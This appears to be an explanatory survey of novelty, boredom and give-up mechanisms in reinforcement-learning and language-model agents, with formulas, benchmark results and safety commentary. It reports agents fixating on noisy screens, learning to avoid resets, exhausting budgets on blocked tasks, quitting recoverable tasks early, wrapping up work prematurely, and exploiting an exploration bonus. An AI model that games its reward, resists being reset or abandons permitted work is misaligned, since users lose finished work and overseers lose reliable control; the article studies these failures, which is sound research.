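# Boredom, novelty and give-up drives in reinforcement-learning agents, and what they mean for safety

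## What novelty, boredom and give-up drives are

In reinforcement learning (RL), a program called an agent learns to act so as to collect as much reward as possible over time. The reward is a number that the designers define, usually to represent the job they want done. Since the early 1990s, researchers have built agents that earn extra reward for meeting or learning something new, and that gradually leave it once it becomes familiar. Researchers have also given agents ways to abandon an activity, or a whole task, that is not producing results. "Curiosity", "boredom" and "giving up" are convenient names for these mechanisms and don't imply that the agents have feelings.

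The mechanisms matter for safety because they bear on two familiar problems with autonomous agents. Some agents keep working on a task long after they should have stopped, and some switch to something nobody asked for. A drive that makes an agent more likely to leave its current activity could plausibly fix the first problem but cause the second.

### The reinforcement-learning loop

A delivery robot, for example, might have to pass ten junctions to get from the loading bay to the mail room. At each junction it turns left or right. One turn leads onward, and the other leads to a dead end, after which the robot has to start again from the loading bay. The robot gets a reward of 1 for reaching the mail room and 0 for everything else. The robot's current junction is the *state*, the turn it makes is the *action*, and its rule for choosing a turn at each junction is its *policy*.

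Training tries to increase the *return*, which Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, define for open-ended tasks as the sum of all rewards still to come, with later ones counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here γ is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1. The *value* of a state is the return the agent can expect from there if it follows its policy. If γ = 0.9 and the robot always makes the correct turn, the last junction has a value of 1, the one before it 0.9, and the first junction 0.9⁹, or about 0.39. Once the robot has learned these values, it no longer has to reach the mail room to find out whether a turn was good, because a correct turn takes it somewhere with a higher value.

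An untrained robot has no values to guide its choices. If it turns at random, it will reach the mail room once in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 attempts on average, and it earns no reward until then. With twenty junctions, the average rises to more than a million attempts. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, calls this the problem of delayed rewards and notes that much of RL is devoted to it. Amin and colleagues point out that a real robot moving at random may also keep repeating unsafe actions.

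So researchers added a second source of reward. Suppose the robot earns a small bonus the first few times it gets to each junction. Passing the first junction now pays at once, then passing the next, and the robot can work its way forward. An idealised robot that repeats every turn which has earned it a bonus needs eleven attempts on average to reach the mail room, against 1,024. In its simplest form the agent's reward becomes

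total reward = task reward + β × novelty reward

where β sets how much novelty counts. The literature also calls the task reward *extrinsic* and the novelty reward *intrinsic* (or a curiosity bonus). The words come from psychology, where intrinsic motivation means doing something for its own sake. Barto concedes that a formal line between the two is elusive, and argues that the learning process works the same way whichever kind it receives.

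The learning algorithm receives a single number that doesn't separate the reward for the job from the bonus. This makes the method easy to use but also risky. If the junction bonuses were large and never shrank, the agent could get more reward from touring the corridors than from delivering the mail, and nothing in the algorithm would favour the mail.

### Schmidhuber's proposal of 1991

An early answer, from the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, was to let the bonus fade by itself. His 1991 paper *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers* presented the idea for agents that build a model of their world, and his *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* restated and revised it later that year.

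The agent has two learning parts, a controller that picks the actions and a world model that predicts what the agent will observe next. After each action, the system compares the prediction with what happened and gives the controller the size of the mismatch as reward. The controller therefore learns to seek situations that the model predicts badly. But the model learns from the same experience, so its predictions improve, the reward shrinks, and the controller turns to parts of the world that are still unpredictable. Schmidhuber described this as getting "bored" with the old situations. This boredom results from the fall in curiosity reward and needs no mechanism of its own. Barto quotes the original paper on this point: "There is no need for devising a separate system".

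Schmidhuber almost immediately saw that rewarding prediction error had a flaw. Some things, such as pure noise, never become predictable, so they would keep producing reward forever. This later became known as the noisy-TV problem. His revised design instead rewarded improvement in the predictions, now usually called learning progress. In a small test world of 100 states, partly random and partly predictable, the revised agent's model reduced its errors up to ten times faster than one trained by random search. The revised algorithm already added the curiosity reward to any external reward.

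Neither version had a rule for stopping. Once a 1991 controller has learned all it can about one part of its world, it moves to another. If the whole world becomes predictable, the curiosity reward falls to zero everywhere and only the external reward still guides the controller.

### Fading interest, switching and stopping

In everyday use, "boredom" refers to several things that an engineer has to build separately. Psychologists have met the same difficulty. *In search of boredom* (Danckert and Elpidorou, 2023), a review of research on human boredom, treats the search for novelty and the rising value of forgone alternatives as rival explanations, and finds that neither explains all the facts.

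Losing interest in a familiar stimulus is the case closest to Schmidhuber's. *Computational Curiosity* (Wu, 2015) cites a psychological definition of one kind of curiosity as a drive that new stimuli arouse and continued exposure reduces. In an agent, the mechanism is a novelty bonus that fades. Only this bonus fades, so a delivery robot will still go down a familiar corridor every morning as long as it is rewarded for reaching the mail room.

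Leaving one activity for a better one depends on comparing them. The opportunity-cost account of boredom fits this case. It holds that doing one thing means giving up the chance to do another, and that boredom signals that a person is giving up more by carrying on. RL researchers often build the activities as *options*, which are reusable sub-policies such as "take the lift to the third floor". Each option has a termination function, a rule for when it hands back control. The robot might leave the lift queue for the ramp because the ramp is quicker today, even though the lift is neither over-familiar nor broken and the robot's task has not changed.

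An agent can also stop the whole task. It does this through a stopping rule, a condition that ends the run, such as a spent budget, a number of failed attempts, or evidence that only a person can remove the obstacle. A robot that finds the mail room locked would report this and hand the parcel back. Fading novelty is a poor substitute for such a rule because it would push the robot to explore something else, still carrying the parcel, instead of ending the run and telling someone.

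### Over-persistence and side pursuits

*Over-persistence* means continuing when further effort is not worthwhile, or when it can succeed only by unacceptable means. The opposite risk is that the agent works on something other than the task. The choice of mechanism matters as much as its setting, so choosing a moderate setting may not be enough to avoid both problems.

A man who phones his insurer and is still listening to the hold music three hours later has over-persisted. If he gets bored after ten minutes, he might put the phone down, start repairing a shelf and miss the clerk who finally picks up. Boredom stops the fruitless listening by giving him something else to do, but it doesn't end the call. A give-up rule, such as hanging up after forty minutes, would end the call without distracting him, but it would sometimes make him hang up just before his turn.

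Danckert and Elpidorou describe a study in which people had to sit in a room with nothing but their thoughts. The room was empty for some participants, while for others it held things to do, such as a half-finished Lego puzzle, that they were not allowed to touch. Those with the puzzle in view reported more boredom, and many participants broke the rules by handling the objects or leaving their seats. Danckert and Elpidorou call this a rational response to rising opportunity costs. People are not RL agents, and the study doesn't show how often a machine would do the same. But the same reasoning applies to any agent that compares its assigned activity with the available alternatives. A prohibition restrains such an agent only if the comparison takes the prohibition into account.

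### How language-model agents differ

Most of the classical work is about agents that start with no knowledge and learn from rewards in a game, a simulation or a robot's surroundings. Many of today's agents are instead built on language models, which are programs that produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time after training on a very large body of writing. A *language-model agent* is such a model working in a loop, where it chooses actions such as searches or commands and reads the results. The ordinary software around the model is the *harness*. According to Modular's *Agent harnesses*, the harness records the conversation, offers the model tools, carries out approved actions, returns the results, and determines whether to prompt the model again or stop.

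RL is still used, mostly to train the language model before anyone uses it. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) maps the classical terms onto this training. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the model. Reward is typically zero until the end, when a checker marks the answer right or wrong, or another model scores it. The discount factor is commonly 1.

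When the discount factor γ is 1 and only success is rewarded, the objective gives an agent no reason to quit. A success after eighty steps counts for as much as a success after eight, and quitting and failing both earn 0, so one more attempt can never lower the expected return. Developers can add a reason to quit by penalizing each step or by rewarding an honest report of failure.

A deployed language-model agent usually has no novelty reward, and its weights, the numbers that training adjusted, stay fixed while it works. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) concludes that such agents explore "stochastically", not curiously. An agent may try many different actions and gather plenty of information without changing the function that turns its context into the next token. The paper defines curiosity as requiring a model of the environment that improves during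 the work, outlasts the context, and steers the agent towards whatever would improve that model further. This demanding definition is close to that of Schmidhuber, a co-author, and the paper leaves open whether computation inside the context could meet part of it. It is hard to dispute, though, that the ordinary set-up has no curiosity bonus to fade, however often the agent reads the same page.

Developers sometimes add a curiosity bonus during training. *CDE* (2025) gives a model extra reward for answers to which it assigned low probability, and caps the bonus at a fraction of the task reward so that the model does not learn to produce improbable nonsense. Amayuelas and colleagues object that this bonus measures novelty in the model's output rather than in the world it acts on. The bonus stops when training ends, so any lasting effect is in the weights.

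When a deployed agent seems to lose interest or quits, the cause usually lies in its training, its prompt or its harness. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives a clear case of quitting that came from the model. Some models wrapped up their work too early as they neared what they treated as the limit of their context, the amount of text they can handle at once. Anthropic's engineers called this "context anxiety". It was strong enough in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that they had the harness start a fresh agent from handover notes. The behaviour had largely gone in Claude Opus 4.5, and they dropped the workaround.

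The same account describes a change of direction that might well look like boredom to someone who saw only the agent's output, but it had a plain source in the prompt. An engineer told a web-design agent to decide, after each round of criticism, whether to refine its design or switch to an entirely different one. Asked for a museum website, the agent had a polished landing page by the ninth round. In the tenth, it scrapped the page and built a three-dimensional gallery with doorways between the rooms.

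A harness can end a run or prolong it. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* describes a mode in which the user sets a goal and a cap, for example five tries. Whenever the working model tries to stop, a second model checks whether the goal has been met and, if not, sends the working model back to continue, up to the cap. The persistence in this mode comes from the harness, whatever the working model would have done alone.

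Making it easier for an agent to stop can also lead it to give up on tasks it could have finished. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave language-model agents solvable software repair tasks, then broke something in the agents' environment, for instance by making the source files read-only. When only outside help could restore progress, 34.0% of runs continued until their budget ran out. Adding a tool for handing the problem to a human, with instructions for its use, reduced that to 6.7%. But when the fault was temporary and would have cleared after two failed calls, ten runs used the tool anyway and returned no repair. Nine of them came from one model, GPT-5.6 Terra, whose success rate on recoverable faults fell from 70.1% to 63.7%.

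## Choosing a reward for novelty

To build an agent that explores, a designer has to measure novelty as a number. The main methods had emerged by 2020: counting visits, measuring prediction errors, imitating a random network, and comparing each moment with the rest of the episode (one attempt at the task, from start to reset). Newer methods mostly refine or combine these. *RLeXplore* (2024), a shared toolkit of novelty rewards, still includes count-based and random-network bonuses as representatives of the state of the art. The choice of measure matters for safety because each one also rewards things the designer didn't intend, such as static on a screen or a narrow escape from an enemy.

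### Counting visits

The simplest method keeps a tally. If the agent has visited state s a total of N(s) times, then

novelty reward = 1/√N(s)

If the bonus is 1/√N, where N is the number of visits to a state, it is 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth. The error in an average of N measurements also shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so the bonus falls at about the same rate as the error in the agent's estimates. Some researchers use 1/N, which falls faster. *RLeXplore* notes that counting is close to optimal in a world with a limited number of states. For a delivery robot with ten junctions, counting is enough.

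Counting is a poor measure of novelty when the agent rarely sees the same thing twice. *Never Give Up* (Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues, 2020) describes a maze in which every piece of wall takes one of five colours at random at every step. An agent that counted whole images would score nearly every one as new, even while standing still.

In *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016), Bellemare and colleagues extended counting to such worlds with *pseudo-counts*. The agent keeps a density model, which assigns each picture a probability based on the pictures so far. Let ρ be the probability of a picture before the agent sees it once more, and ρ′ the probability afterwards. The pseudo-count is

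N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

Suppose a picture has turned up once in ten steps. A model that tracks frequencies gives ρ = 1/10, then ρ′ = 2/11 after one more sighting, and the formula returns a count of exactly 1. Another sighting of a very familiar picture barely changes the model's estimate, so ρ′ − ρ is tiny and the count is large. Because the model generalises, a corridor in evening light can get a high count because it resembles the same corridor at noon. The method therefore suits worlds where pictures vary but similar pictures mean the same thing.

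A standard test is *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player collects keys and dodges traps, and rewards are hundreds of steps apart. The best agents from the pseudo-count period found about half of its rooms.

### Prediction error in learned features

Schmidhuber's first design rewarded an agent for errors in predicting what it would observe next. With camera images, much of that error comes from details that have nothing to do with the agent. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017), Pathak and colleagues had the agent predict a compressed description of the next image instead. A network φ turns each observation into a list of numbers, called features, and two models use them:

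1. An inverse model takes the features before and after a step and works out which action the agent took. Training on this problem shapes φ.
2. A forward model takes the current features and the action, and predicts the next features. Its error becomes the reward.

In symbols, with s′ for the next state and f for the forward model,

novelty reward = ‖f(φ(s), a) − φ(s′)‖²

where the double bars and the square mean the sum of the squared differences. The inverse model gives φ no reason to record anything that the agent's actions don't affect. If trees sway outside the mail-room window, their movement doesn't help to identify whether the robot turned left or right, so the features can leave it out. Pathak and colleagues concluded that the agent would receive no reward for reaching inherently unpredictable states, which later experiments showed to be too strong.

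*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) tested agents rewarded only for prediction error in 54 games and simulations. Agents that predicted raw pixels did badly everywhere. Agents that predicted inverse-model features scored higher than random play in 75% of the Atari games, and agents that predicted features from a fixed random network did so in 70%. One curious agent discovered 11 levels of *Super Mario Bros.* Burda and colleagues argue that the agents made progress because game designers tend to put new sights where players advance. In some games, though, the curious agents did worse than random play. Prediction error is a suitable reward when actions with surprising consequences also tend to advance the task, and an agent's designer can't assume that outside games.

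The study also removed the signal that marks the end of a game, so that dying only sent the agent back to the start. The agents still learned to avoid dying, because the start was familiar and predictable and so gave them little reward. A curiosity reward can therefore make an agent avoid being reset even when it isn't rewarded for survival.

### Random network distillation

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, dropped the prediction of the future altogether. In their method, RND, a neural network f with random weights that never change turns each observation into a list of numbers. A second network f̂ learns to reproduce those numbers from the observations that the agent collects. The reward is the remaining mismatch:

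novelty reward = ‖f̂(s) − f(s)‖²

Random network distillation (RND) trains a network to predict the arbitrary outputs of a fixed, randomly initialized network. Networks tend to be more accurate on inputs that resemble their training data, so a large prediction error indicates an unfamiliar observation. RND measures how new the observation is, whereas the forward model measures how new the effects of the agent's actions are. The correct output depends only on the current observation, so chance doesn't affect it.

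RND takes little compute and runs easily across many parallel copies of a game, so it suits large-scale training on images. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, agents with no task reward consistently found more than half of the rooms. When the game's rewards were added, the best agent often found 22 of the first level's 24 rooms, and the method beat the average human score without human demonstrations. Most of the experiments used 1.97 billion frames each.

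In one recorded episode, the bonus spiked at several moments when the character lost a life or narrowly escaped an enemy. RND cannot distinguish helpful rare events from harmful ones.

Burda and colleagues considered the objection that a good enough second network would copy the random one everywhere, which would end the bonus even for new observations. This didn't happen in a small test on handwritten digits, where the error on a rare digit fell only as the network saw more examples of it. However, *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) lists this loss of signal over long training as one of RND's two serious drawbacks, along with the random network's need for careful initialisation. A more recent successor, *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025), draws the target numbers from a normal distribution to make the bonus more consistent. Its analysis assumes that the distributions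 for different states are independent, which the paper says may not hold for similar states.

### Novelty within an episode

If a novelty bonus fades over the agent's whole lifetime, the agent has no reason to return to a familiar room, even if an unexplored door leads out of it. *Never Give Up* addresses this with a memory that empties at the start of each episode, so familiar rooms can earn a bonus again. The title refers to exploring throughout training, not to refusing to abandon a task.

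At each step, the system compares the current features with those it has stored during the episode. It adds up the similarities to the nearest matches and treats the sum as a visit count:

episodic reward = 1 / (√(sum of similarities) + c)

The constant c, set at 0.001, keeps the reward finite when nothing in memory is similar. The features come from an inverse model, so that flickering walls count for little. The system then multiplies the result by a lifetime factor:

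novelty reward = episodic reward × min(max(α, 1), 5)

Here α is the RND error relative to its running average, so a place that is new over the agent's lifetime can earn the agent up to five times as much reward. Once the whole world is familiar, the factor settles at 1, but the episodic reward remains. A delivery robot with this bonus would be rewarded for touring the building every morning, no matter how often it had done so before. The bonus suits tasks in which the agent has to cross familiar ground to reach something unknown.

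Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues reported a mean score of 8,400 on *Pitfall!*, where no earlier method had scored above zero without demonstrations or hand-made features. But they noted that exploration driven by a permanent bonus "cannot be easily turned off", so they trained a family of policies in one network, including one with β = 0 that optimizes only the task reward.

*Never Give Up* also needs a lot of experience. *Beyond Surprise* (Le, Do and colleagues, 2024) compared several methods on six hard Atari games with only 50 million frames of training. On a scale where 100 is human performance, *Never Give Up* averaged 31 and RND averaged 51.

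### The noisy-TV problem

Suppose a robot's reward is its squared prediction error, and it can either walk down a corridor or watch a screen that shows +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each walk halves the error in predicting the corridor, so the rewards are 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, and their total never exceeds 2. The best possible prediction for the screen is 0, midway between the two outcomes, which gives a squared error of 1 at every step. By the tenth step, the robot gets a reward of about 0.002 from the corridor but still gets 1 from the screen.

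Even with discounting, the robot maximises its reward by sitting and watching the screen. With γ = 0.99, an endless reward of 1 per step from the screen is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, while a completely new corridor is worth slightly less than 2. The drive was supposed to make the agent move on, but it now keeps the agent in place, causing both over-persistence and a side pursuit.

Improving the model doesn't help either. Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues (2023) point out in *Curiosity in Hindsight* that even with infinite experience, the expected reward falls only to the entropy of the outcome, a measure of its randomness. This holds when the error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened. For a fair coin, the entropy is one bit per step. Burda and colleagues warn in their large-scale study that an agent can fall into the same trap even without true randomness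 if its model is too simple, learns poorly or lacks information about part of the world.

The researchers hadn't seen the problem in their games, so they built a test. The agent had to cross a simulated three-dimensional maze of nine rooms, starting in the room furthest from the goal. It could move forward, look left or right by 15 degrees, or do nothing, and it received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. No agent found the goal without curiosity, but agents with a curiosity bonus added to the task reward typically learned to reach it every time.

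Burda and colleagues then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, both with random features and with the inverse-model features that had seemed immune to noise. The inverse model probably failed because the agent's own action now caused the noise. Features that record the picture help the model predict whether the agent changed the channel, so training favours them. In long enough runs, agents sometimes still learned to reach the goal consistently, but they also had a task reward drawing them towards it, which an agent driven by curiosity alone would lack.

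Some games already contain such traps. In the Atari game *Bank Heist*, the player drives through mazes robbing banks and can drop dynamite. The banks move to random places whenever the car leaves a maze and returns, and the dynamite explodes at unpredictable moments. *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021) found that an agent trained only on prediction error in inverse-model features went in and out of the maze endlessly, dropping dynamite. Banks sometimes reappeared right on top of the car, so the agent's score rose even though the area it explored shrank sharply, which made the score a misleading measure of exploration.

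### Separating noise from novelty

Counting and RND soon give little reward for the coin-flip screen because its only two pictures become familiar. Static is harder to handle because every burst is a new picture, and RND rewards new pictures. Schmidhuber's own remedy was to reward learning progress, but Burda and colleagues thought this required too much computation at scale. Later researchers have tried other ways to remove the noise from the reward.

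Mavor-Parker and colleagues have the model predict how wrong it is going to be. For each step, it outputs a best guess and a variance, which is its estimate of the error that no amount of learning could remove. The agent earns only the excess:

novelty reward = squared error − η × predicted variance

For the coin-flip screen, the squared error is 1 and the variance is 1, so with η = 1 the reward is 0. Training penalises variance predictions that are too high for the actual errors, which stops the model from predicting high noise everywhere.

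They tested this in small grid worlds of four and six rooms, where one action filled about half of the agent's view with random values. Ordinary prediction-error agents visited far fewer states when that action was available, while the noise-subtracting agents were almost unaffected. In *Super Mario Bros.* and *Space Invaders*, an extra action replaced the game image with an unrelated photograph. The noise-subtracting agents did better than agents using RND or inverse-model curiosity, which kept choosing that action. Without the extra action, the RND and inverse-model agents did better than the noise-subtracting agents, which predicted raw pixels.

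A weakness is that the subtraction relies on variance estimates, which Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge become less reliable the further an agent goes into unfamiliar territory, where they matter most for exploration. If the model mistakes something new for noise, the subtraction removes the agent's reward for investigating it.

Jarrett and colleagues ask instead whether an outcome makes sense afterwards. Someone who bets on a six and loses couldn't have predicted the loss, but can explain it fully by supposing that the die landed on another number. Their system works in three steps:

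1. After each action, one network produces a code Z that summarises whatever was unpredictable about the outcome.
2. A second network reconstructs the outcome from the previous state, the action and Z.
3. The agent's reward is the reconstruction error plus a measure of how much Z depends on the previous state and action.

For the coin-flip screen, Z records which side came up, so the reconstruction is perfect and the reward vanishes. Without the dependence measure, Z could copy the whole outcome, including the parts the agent could have learned to predict, and the reward would vanish everywhere.

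The main test was a maze with four moving blocks that the agent had to get past. When the blocks moved at random, the ordinary prediction-error agent rarely got beyond the second, whereas the hindsight agent explored the whole maze. When doing nothing filled the view with static, the ordinary agent kept choosing to do nothing, and RND also did much worse. The hindsight agent did as well as it had without noise. In *Montezuma's Revenge* with "sticky" actions, where the game sometimes repeats the previous action instead of the chosen one, the hindsight agent found most of the rooms, while the ordinary agent made almost no progress on curiosity alone.

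The method needs two more networks than ordinary curiosity, one to produce Z and one to estimate the dependence. The proof that its rewards vanish assumes that the networks can represent the world exactly. The broadest test, on ten hard Atari games, used a single run per game.

The results for *Bank Heist* also conflict. Jarrett and colleagues found that an agent caught by the random banks scored far worse than the hindsight agent, whereas Mavor-Parker and colleagues found that being caught raised the score. Both results may be right, since the agents used different prediction methods. Even so, the score isn't a reliable sign of whether an agent has escaped the random banks.

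In a third approach, Le and colleagues train a memory network to reproduce the patterns of past prediction errors, using the whole pattern of each error and not just its size. The agent earns reward only to the extent that the network fails to reproduce the current pattern, so a large error of a familiar kind earns little reward.

In the maze, the agent carried a television and could watch fresh static at any time. RND with the memory earned an average task reward of about 0.9, roughly 25% more than RND alone but only slightly more than the 0.85 earned by an agent with no novelty reward. Static still gave the agent with the memory its highest novelty reward, though less than under RND alone.

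Le and colleagues also tried the memory on three grid-world tasks without a television. The figures are average task returns multiplied by 100.

| Task | No bonus | RND | RND with memory | Inverse-model curiosity | Inverse-model curiosity with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the key and open the door | 0.0 | 48.3 | 79.3 | 5.9 | 4.7 |
| Avoid moving obstacles | −27.0 | −13.6 | 70.8 | −27.7 | 43.6 |
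| Cross a field of lava | 78.0 | 25.0 | 71.1 | 56.2 | 84.6 |

The lava task is the most worrying for safety. The states next to the lava were vivid and hard to predict, so they attracted the curious agents, which often died in the lava. Adding RND cut the return from 78 to 25, although the results varied widely between runs. The memory recovered most of the lost return, but of the four kinds of curiosity that Le and colleagues tested, only the inverse-model version with memory did better than no bonus. A novelty reward helps when the task reward is too rare to find by chance, as in the key task, but it may only add danger where ordinary training already works.

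### Novelty rewards for language models

In language-model training, the agent mostly encounters its own text, so designers need a way to measure how novel an answer is. *CDE* tried counting similar answers by converting each chain of reasoning into a list of numbers and sorting the lists into cells. Most answers fell in the same cell or in neighbouring ones, so the counts could hardly distinguish one line of reasoning from another.

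*CDE* therefore uses the model's own probabilities. If the model gave probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_T to the T tokens of its answer, then

novelty reward = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_T) / T

This is the logarithm of the answer's *perplexity*, a standard measure of how unexpected a text is to a model. Before scaling, the bonus is about 0.11 if every token has a probability of 0.9, and about 0.69 if every token has a probability of 0.5. Training therefore favours correct answers that the model found unlikely over those it found likely. Confident wrong answers fare worse than other wrong answers because they get a smaller bonus.

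A second version of *CDE* uses the critic, a component of some training methods that estimates the reward an unfinished answer will eventually get. It gives the critic several output heads, trains each on a different sample of the answers, and uses the spread of their estimates as the bonus. Their estimates differ most on text unlike anything in training. In a simplified mathematical setting, the spread is equivalent to a count-based bonus, and in practice it shrank steadily during training.

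The gains were modest. On four mathematics benchmarks, the perplexity bonus raised a small model's average accuracy from 48.2% to 50.6% under GRPO, a training method that scores each answer against others to the same question. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, the share of problems the model solved at least once in 16 attempts rose from 41.9% to 48.5%. Under PPO, a critic with sixteen heads raised the average from 46.5% to 48.6%, while one with two heads made almost no difference. When the perplexity bonus stayed at full strength throughout training, the average was 48.2%, the same as with no bonus.

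*Guided-RLVR* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a small controller to detect sentence endings where the model is uncertain how to continue. At those points, the controller raises the probability of a word that could redirect the reasoning, such as "Wait" or "However". If the final answer is correct, the model receives a bonus based on how much its reasoning lowers the answer's perplexity. This is close to the opposite of the earlier *CDE*, which rewards answers with high perplexity.

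The method had the highest average in all four combinations of two models and two training methods, beating the next-best method by 1.1 to 2.8 percentage points. Part of the advantage may come from extra training data, since the controller first learned from another model's reasoning. On MATH, a set of competition-style problems, accuracy on a single attempt was 62.1% with plain GRPO, 64.0% with the new method without that extra training, and 65.6% with it.

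Yang and colleagues also report negative results for two rival methods, one that favours uncertainty in the choice of the next token and one that rewards answers with unusual internal representations. With a 7-billion-parameter model on MATH, both methods produced answers that were less varied than those from plain GRPO, in wording and in the equations they used. The same methods raised average scores considerably on another model. Developers still have to measure the variety of the answers directly, because a reward labelled "exploration" doesn't guarantee more exploration.

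The *Guided-RLVR* bonus was also easy to misuse. When wrong answers could earn it too, single-attempt accuracy on MATH fell from 65.6% to 64.6%. The bonus worked best at a weight of 0.01, and accuracy was generally lower and less stable at the other two weights tested, 0.1 and 1. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the bonus measuring the model's certainty in an answer, which reasoning can increase without making the answer right.

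## Making interest fade with boredom

A novelty bonus based on visit counts fades as the agent returns to a place, whether or not it has learned anything there. A bonus based on prediction error may never fade if the agent is watching something random, such as TV static, because it stays unpredictable (the noisy-TV problem). A designer who adds boredom has to decide what should make the agent lose interest. Researchers have tied boredom to how much the agent is still learning, how routine its own behaviour has become, and what it could gain by doing something else.

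### Rewarding learning progress

Take again the robot whose prediction error halves with each walk down a corridor (1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on) but stays at 1 for the random screen. Schmidhuber's revised design of 1991 pays for the fall in the error:

learning progress = error before learning − error after learning

The corridor now gives rewards of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, for a total of 1. The screen gives 1 − 1 = 0 every time. Even after the robot has walked the corridor ten times, the next walk gives about 0.0005, so the corridor is still a better choice than the screen.

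Progress is harder to measure when no two observations are alike. Some bursts of static fall closer to the model's prediction than others by chance, so a robot that compared its error on one burst with its error on the next would sometimes record progress when its model had not improved.

Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, offer a way around this, called Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM). It needs two networks. A dynamics model predicts the next observation from the current one and the action. An error model predicts how wrong the dynamics model would have been before its latest update. The system works in a cycle:

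1. The agent acts, and the system calculates the logarithm of the dynamics model's mean squared error on the new observation.
2. The system stores the experience in one memory and the error in another, which has a fixed size.
3. Once the second memory is full, the agent starts to receive a novelty reward, which is the error model's prediction minus the actual error.
4. The system adds this reward, multiplied by β, to the task reward and updates the policy.
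5. Every N steps, both networks train on their memories. The error model learns from errors that the dynamics model made before this update, so it always describes the previous version.

In symbols, with ε for the logarithm of the error,

novelty reward = expected ε of the previous model − ε of the current model

A simpler design would keep a copy of the old dynamics model and run it on the same observation. Assuming independent, normally distributed noise, Hou and colleagues prove that a comparison with a single earlier model can come out negative even when the agent has learned something, and that using an expected error avoids this.

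With the logarithm, halving the error always earns a reward of log 2, or about 0.69, whether the error falls from 1 to 1/2 or from 1/512 to 1/1,024. If the error in the corridor kept halving forever, the robot would never get bored with the corridor, so LPM relies on the model's error levelling off to make interest fade.

In a test with handwritten digits, an image of a 0 always led to that same image again, while an image of a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. The LPM reward reached zero for both after about 150 steps. The noise-subtracting method of Mavor-Parker and colleagues took about 400 steps, and rewarded the two cases differently until then. A third method, which rewarded images that were unlike those in memory, gave higher rewards for the random digits throughout.

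Hou and colleagues then measured exploration without any task reward. In a three-room maze with 2,176 places to visit, LPM finished narrowly behind the best method when there was no noise. It came first when one wall showed static, and also when the agent saw a random photograph whenever it stood idle. They also used a simulated car in a valley, with an extra action that froze the car and returned random readings. The table gives the average share of the car's possible positions and speeds that each method explored.

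| Novelty reward | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| LPM | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement among several models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Inverse-model curiosity | 90.9% | 12.8% |
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Noise subtraction | 33.0% | 13.2% |

LPM's protection against noise has a drawback, because LPM explored less than several rivals in the quiet version. Its six-point lead in the noisy version is uncertain, since there were only five runs and their results varied widely. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the fall of inverse-model curiosity from 91% to 13%.

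On *Montezuma's Revenge*, the LPM reward followed the pattern expected of boredom. It shrank as the agent ran out of new things to learn, then jumped after about 20 million steps, when the agent entered a part of the game it had never seen. The agent was scoring points by then, whereas an agent using RND took 50 million steps to do so.

### Devaluing what the agent already knows

A delivery robot that always turns left at a junction may know exactly what lies to the right. Turning right wouldn't improve its predictions, but its behaviour has become monotonous. *Boredom-Driven Curious Learning by Homeo-Heterostatic Value Gradients* (Yu, Chang and Kanai, 2019) treats boredom as a response to this kind of routine. "Homeo-heterostatic" refers to the combination of a homeostatic drive, which settles the agent into a comfortable state, and a heterostatic drive, which pushes it out of that state.

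The agent has two models of what will happen next. The forward model P knows the current state and the chosen action. The meta-model Q knows only the state, so it has to guess from what the agent usually does. Yu and colleagues compare them to a thrower, who knows where the ball is going, and a catcher, who has only seen earlier throws. The gap between the two models is their Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

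gap = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × log [P(s′ | s, a) / Q(s′ | s)]

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. Training Q to close this gap is *devaluation*, which Yu and colleagues equate with boredom. The agent's reward is the *devaluation progress*, the amount by which one update reduces the gap.

Suppose the robot turns left nine times out of ten and each turn always leads to the corridor on that side. Q gives the left corridor a probability of 0.9 and the right corridor 0.1. The gap is −log 0.9, or about 0.11, for a left turn, and −log 0.1, or about 2.30, for a right turn. If a right turn raises Q's probability for the right corridor to 0.2, the gap falls to 1.61 and the robot receives a reward of 0.69. A comparable update after a left turn raises 0.9 to about 0.91, for a reward of about 0.01. The robot therefore gets more reward for turning right until that becomes routine too.

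Yu and colleagues reward the reduction in the gap because, by their analysis, rewarding the gap itself would drive the agent towards repeating a single action. They also point out that once Q can predict everything, the agent could reasonably stop acting and save its energy, but they chose to make it look for new outcomes instead. A designer worried about side pursuits might well choose to let it stop.

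The researchers tested the agents, without any task reward, in a simulated square with one point that pulled them in and several that pushed them away. Each agent explored for 30,000 steps and then trained its forward model on the data it had collected. They measured the model's error on an evenly spaced sample of states and actions, in 128 runs for each type of agent. The average error was 1.24% for the boredom agent and 1.29% for an agent rewarded for learning progress. An agent moving at random got stuck near the attracting point, and its error was 22.1%.

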